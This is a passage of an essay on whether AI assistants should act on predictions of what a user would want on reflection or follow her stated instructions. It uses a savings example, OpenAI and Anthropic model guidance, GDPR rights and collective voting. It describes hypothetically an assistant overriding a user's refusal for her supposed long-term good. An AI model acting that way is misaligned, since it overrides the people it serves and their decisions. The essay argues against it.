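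**Literal instructions.** Nadia said to keep her savings in cash. She didn't mean banknotes. She probably meant a bank deposit, but many brokers also list money market funds, which make very short-term loans, under "cash". A deposit she can't touch for five years is cash too. Anthropic asks Claude to take requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", and gives an example of each mistake. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options, so offering just one could be too literal. Someone who asks for help with an essay's flow probably doesn't want new arguments, so changing the content would be too liberal.

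**Stated goals.** Suppose Nadia once explained that she wants cash so that she can pay the rent if she loses her job. That rules out the five-year deposit. But she also has more general goals. She wants to be able to pay the rent because she wants to be secure, and she wants to be secure because she wants a good life. If the assistant works from "a good life", it can argue for the index fund again and describe the purchase as serving her own stated goal. The assistant should therefore use the most specific goal she has given, and only to choose between two readings of her instruction, not to replace it.

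**Asking each time** still leaves the assistant to decide which matters are worth a question, which options to list, and what to mention about each. It could truthfully describe cash as "protected from market falls" or as "losing value to inflation". She also can't always answer, and if the assistant asked about all sixty payments in a busy month, she would soon approve them without reading.

There is a more technical way for idealization to return. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes the model that many value learners use to interpret choices, which researchers have extended to what people say. The probability that someone picks an option c rises with its value to them, U(c), according to

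P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)]),

where β measures how reliably the person picks what is better. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best option.

Suppose the assistant starts out 90% sure that the fund is better for Nadia, and assumes that the better option is better by one unit. If she then says "cash", the probability that cash is better for her rises from 10% to about 69% with β = 3, but only to about 11% with β = 0.1. With the lower figure, the assistant would take her answers into account but almost never change its plans. Data can't fully settle which value of β is right. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that observed behaviour fits some absurd theories as well as sensible ones, including the theory that people systematically choose what they like least. Even favouring simple theories doesn't remove the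 problem.

Problems begin when the assistant treats what a person says as a noisy measurement of what would be good for her. For a fallback standard, it should treat her words as an instruction and work out only what they mean.

Some other standards need less information about the person. The assistant could follow the norms of its role, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes for AI in general, and do what a good clerk would do for any client. This suits people who have refused any profile, though they will get service suited to an average client. The person could instead name a relative to decide for them, which works if the relative is willing and easy to reach.

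The simplest fallback is to do nothing, but some systems, such as news apps, can't. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't use profiling. A platform might do this by showing the newest items first, which favours whoever posts most often. The platform is still choosing a standard, but it isn't guessing what each reader would want if they were wiser.

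Yudkowsky calls a person's actual decision "ground zero", the starting point of his scale of distances. An assistant can't stay exactly there, because what people say has gaps, but it can idealize very little if it limits itself to one kind of question. It may ask how the actual Nadia, knowing what she knows today, would reply if someone asked which of two things she meant, but not how she would reply after learning something new. For example, it may ask "Did she mean an account she can withdraw from?" but not "Would she still want cash if she understood inflation?"

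The assistant is still predicting an answer that Nadia hasn't given. But the prediction is about what she meant, so she can correct it immediately, and nobody can tell her to study first. If she has refused to be profiled, the assistant has to go by what most people would mean by the same words.

A workable fallback might then have four steps:

1. Follow her latest clear instruction, in the ordinary meaning of its words.
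2. If it has more than one reasonable meaning, use the most specific purpose she has stated to choose between them.
3. If that doesn't settle it, and the difference is larger than a limit she has set, ask her.
4. If she can't answer in time, choose the option that keeps to her words and is easiest to reverse, and tell her.

The first position gives little support for this list, because none of the steps is meant to find the best result. The second supports it strongly. Under the third, the list would be acceptable for Nadia's savings but might need an extra step where a mistake could be disastrous.

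### A year with Nadia's settings

When Nadia sets up the assistant in January, it asks what she wants it to do when its predictions conflict with what she says. For everything it manages, she lets it keep a profile and make predictions, but not act on them against her word. She sets the limit for questions at a week's rent, asks for one report a year on the index fund, and keeps her old rule to hold any transfer she orders after midnight. She also lets it hold a payment for a day if it suspects fraud. When she tells it to keep her savings in cash, it reads the instruction back and she confirms it.

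In February the assistant becomes more optimistic about shares. It makes a note for the annual report and does nothing else.

In April her bank announces that it is closing her type of account. If she doesn't choose a new one within a week, the bank will move her money into a "cautious growth" fund, which is one-third shares, so doing nothing would now break her instruction. The assistant messages her, but she is walking in the mountains and has no signal. Of the two deposits available, one pays more interest but locks the money up for two years, and the other lets her withdraw at any time. Because she has said the money is for rent if she loses her job, the assistant picks the second and leaves her a message explaining why. When she gets back, she moves the money to a different bank because she prefers its app. The assistant records her new choice and doesn't rate her judgement lower for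 giving up a little interest.

At one in the morning in August, after a long day, she tells the assistant to just do whatever she would want. This would end her refusal, so the assistant waits until the morning. It then explains that the change would let it move her savings without asking, and shows her how its past predictions turned out. Of their twelve disagreements since January, she later agreed with the assistant in four and was happy with what she had said in the other eight. She decides to keep the setting as it is. If she had said yes, the assistant would have asked again the next day before changing anything.

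In October it sends her accounts and her instructions to a tax program. The program recommends a tax-free account that holds shares. The assistant adds the recommendation to the annual report.

The report arrives the following January and shows that, for every 10,000 she had in savings, cash earned 200 over the year and the index fund would have earned 900. She reads it and leaves her savings in cash.

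Someone who favours idealizing can fairly say that the design cost Nadia 700 for every 10,000, and that the assistant foresaw this. The fund might have fallen in another year, but the expected cost is still real, and a designer shouldn't hide it. In return, Nadia could use the assistant's predictions without having to guard her account against them. If she had expected it to act on everything it inferred, she might also have refused the profile, and the assistant would have had less information about her when the bank closed her account.

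### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

The leading AI companies already give their models guidance on some of these choices. OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models become more capable, they need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of people's preferences.

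In a passage that Mowshowitz reproduces, OpenAI asks its GPT models to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, to consequences they have overlooked, or to a chance to think more carefully. For example, a model can point out that someone about to send an angry email might regret it later. This is partly a step towards idealizing the user. But OpenAI adds that the model shouldn't treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". It also warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism or worse. The first point is close to Dworkin's objection to hypothetical contracts, and the second is close to Berlin's objection to "real" selves.

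OpenAI comes close to treating a user's refusal as decisive when a model might act against what the user has said. Mowshowitz summarizes the approach as warning people that they are making a mistake and then letting them make it. OpenAI applies the same approach to instructions from developers and from itself. The guidance points the other way when people refuse to be tracked or to have their second thoughts imagined, because both are now part of the model's job. Mowshowitz also reports that models should work what they remember into their answers silently or naturally where possible. This probably makes for better conversation, but people can't object to a profile they haven't noticed. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that people need to understand how and why AI is treating them as it does, so that they can question it. A page listing what the assistant has inferred about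 its user would help them do that.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. The constitution it published in January 2026 recognises a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview", and asks Claude to care about people's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. Claude can point out other bugs it notices in someone's code but need not fix them. These are good principles for a case like Nadia's. However, Anthropic also asks Claude to balance autonomy against other considerations, including wellbeing. In Groll's terms, this could make a refusal only substantially decisive, so that a large enough gain in wellbeing might outweigh it. Another of Anthropic's examples, in which Claude fixes a bug the user's way, suggests that it intends a refusal to carry more weight than that.

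Anthropic's account of when to use rules supports a firmer commitment to respecting refusals. Anthropic generally prefers judgement, but favors clear rules when mistakes would be very serious, when judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. A bank's assistant that decides whether customers really mean "no" meets at least the last two conditions. Anthropic already uses something like a firm rule for human oversight. It wants Claude not to undermine legitimate oversight even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning, though it says this doesn't mean doing whatever an individual user says.

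Businesses that build on a model also give it instructions. As Newsroom America explains, developers direct their applications within the limits OpenAI sets, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developers. Anthropic likewise respects the right of operators, the businesses that build on Claude, to make reasonable product decisions without justifying them. If Nadia's bank built its assistant on one of these models, whether the assistant accepted her refusal would depend partly on how the bank set it up. Both companies are describing how they want their models to behave, and Anthropic acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as intended.

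### Rights to object under European law

People in the European Union also have legal rights that a company can't remove in its settings. Two rights in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) are relevant to idealization, but both have large gaps.

Article 21 lets people object to a company's use of their personal data, including profiling, on grounds relating to their particular situation. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons that override the person's interests, or needs the data for a legal claim. This right applies only when the company justifies using the data by its own legitimate interests or by a public task. If Nadia's bank says it needs the profile to perform its contract with her, she can't use Article 21. She would have to dispute whether the profile was necessary, or close the account. If the bank relies on her consent, she can withdraw it at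 any time. But when a company uses personal data for direct marketing, people can object without giving a reason, and the company must stop. Nadia could therefore stop the bank from profiling her to sell her its own index fund.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Moving all of Nadia's savings would probably count, while choosing which day to pay her gas bill wouldn't. The right doesn't apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person express their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

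In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. So a company can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

Article 21 is mostly about the profile, and Article 22 is about acting on it. Neither deals specifically with the better-informed self. More importantly, neither gives Nadia a right to have her instruction followed. If she contested the purchase of the fund, a bank employee could review it, agree with the assistant about her long-term interests, and leave the money in the fund. Article 22 protects her from decisions made by a machine alone, but she objects to anyone making this decision for her.

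Recent legal changes and proposals have both strengthened and weakened people's protections against automated decisions. In February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles a company applied to their data in an automated decision, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22 with looser rules. Companies can now make most significant automated decisions if they tell people about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The limits are stricter for sensitive data such as health records. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have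 made the same decision.

Even if Nadia had a perfect right to object to profiling, the bank could make a fairly good guess about her without her data by learning from customers who didn't object. If it knows her age and roughly what she earns, it can look at what similar people chose after learning about investing. The simple rule for predicting patients' wishes needed even less information. Nadia's sister might also mention Nadia in messages to her own assistant.

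The GDPR covers a prediction about Nadia once the bank links it to her, but she can't stop the bank from learning from other people, who may be happy to help. Her refusal might even make her easier to predict, if customers who refuse tend to resemble each other. Deleting her profile is therefore not enough. To be useful, her refusal must also bar the bank from using what it has learned from others to decide whether to do what she says.

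### When one decision covers everyone

Nadia can keep her own savings in cash without changing anyone else's. A system like CEV is much harder to refuse because it acts for everyone at once.

Yudkowsky thinks the alternative, an AI that serves each person's extrapolated wishes separately, could make sense as a final arrangement but not as a starting point. A collective process can turn itself into an individual one, but he argues that separate individual processes have no way to rewrite the rules that divide people up and govern how they interact. The programmers would therefore have to get those rules permanently right on the first attempt, including whether chimpanzees count and what to do about babies. A six-month-old has no wish to become an ordinary adult, so extrapolating its wishes in isolation might produce some strange kind of super-infant.

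Yudkowsky had admitted that 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, and one reader, Christian Rovner, wanted the process to rule that out. Yudkowsky asked whether Rovner would want a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him if he didn't share it. "Not over me, but over themselves," Rovner replied. Yudkowsky answered that this would build an individual process into the structure. When Rovner said that libertarians don't impose their wishes on others, Yudkowsky told him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind. Yudkowsky guessed that whatever replaced the first process would contain a bill of rights, but he wouldn't write one himself because he expected to get at least three rights out of ten wrong.

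Yudkowsky's modesty is attractive, and his example of babies is a good argument for not leaving everyone to their own extrapolated wishes. But it concerns people who can't answer. Rovner was asking on behalf of people who can, and Nadia asks for the same thing. Starting with a collective process isn't neutral either, as Yudkowsky recognises when he writes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". A collective process could later release people, but only if enough of humanity's extrapolated selves agreed, so the refuser would need permission from the process she was refusing. An individual opt-out that she could cancel at any time would also be easier to correct than many of the mistakes that worry Yudkowsky.

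Thomas Cederborg, who has written about this problem on the forum LessWrong, proposes a more limited protection. He thinks each person should have meaningful influence over whether an AI adopts preferences that concern that person. He worries about people, such as fanatics, who sincerely want an AI to hurt those they regard as heretics. His proposal would give the heretics a special say over that wish, which they would not have if the AI simply combined everyone's wishes. It would also give Nadia a say over other people's wish for an AI to manage her savings for her own good.

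It is hard to know how far to take Cederborg's proposal, because many preferences concern other people. Nadia's neighbour wants her to play music quietly, and she can't reasonably expect to veto that wish. The proposal works best for wishes about how someone else's own life should go, which brings back Berlin's problem of where a person's own sphere ends.

When a decision concerns everybody equally, an AI needs a way to count the people who refuse idealization. Suppose 100 employees share a pension fund that can hold only one portfolio, and an AI has to choose by majority between A, which is mostly shares, and B, which is mostly cash. Seventy employees accept idealization, and their idealized preferences split 45 to 25 in favour of A. The other thirty refuse. The AI predicts that they would split 20 to 10 for A if it idealized them, but their stated preferences are 4 for A and 26 for B.

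| How the AI treats the thirty who refuse | Votes for A | Votes for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealizes them anyway | 45 + 20 = 65 | 25 + 10 = 35 | A |
| Leaves them out | 45 | 25 | A |
| Counts what they say | 45 + 4 = 49 | 25 + 26 = 51 | B |

Leaving the refusers out avoids speaking for them, but it gives the same result as overriding them, and they lose their votes because they refused. People who distrust a system with this kind of opt-out have no effect on what it does, even though it never idealizes anyone without permission. Only the last method lets people refuse idealization and still take part.

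One of the seventy could object that mixing two kinds of vote is unfair, because his has gone through a process that corrects mistakes and a less informed vote now cancels it. However, he chose that process for himself, and that gave him no authority over anyone else's vote. Ordinary elections also count the votes of people who haven't studied the issues. If he thinks the refusers are wrong, he can try to convince them before they vote.

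Counting people as they wish doesn't entitle them to win. If six of the refusers had chosen A and 24 had chosen B, A would have won by 51 to 49, and the refusers would have had to accept that result because the fund belongs to everyone. A result this close also gives whoever runs the system a strong reason to press the refusers to accept idealization. Sixteen of the thirty would move from B to A if the AI idealized them, so persuading two typical refusers would be about enough to erase B's lead. Limits on how often an assistant may ask would therefore matter even more here than they do for Nadia's savings.

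Avoiding the vote would be better still. If the fund could hold a separate account for each employee, the seventy could have the portfolios they would choose on reflection, and the thirty could have the ones they asked for.
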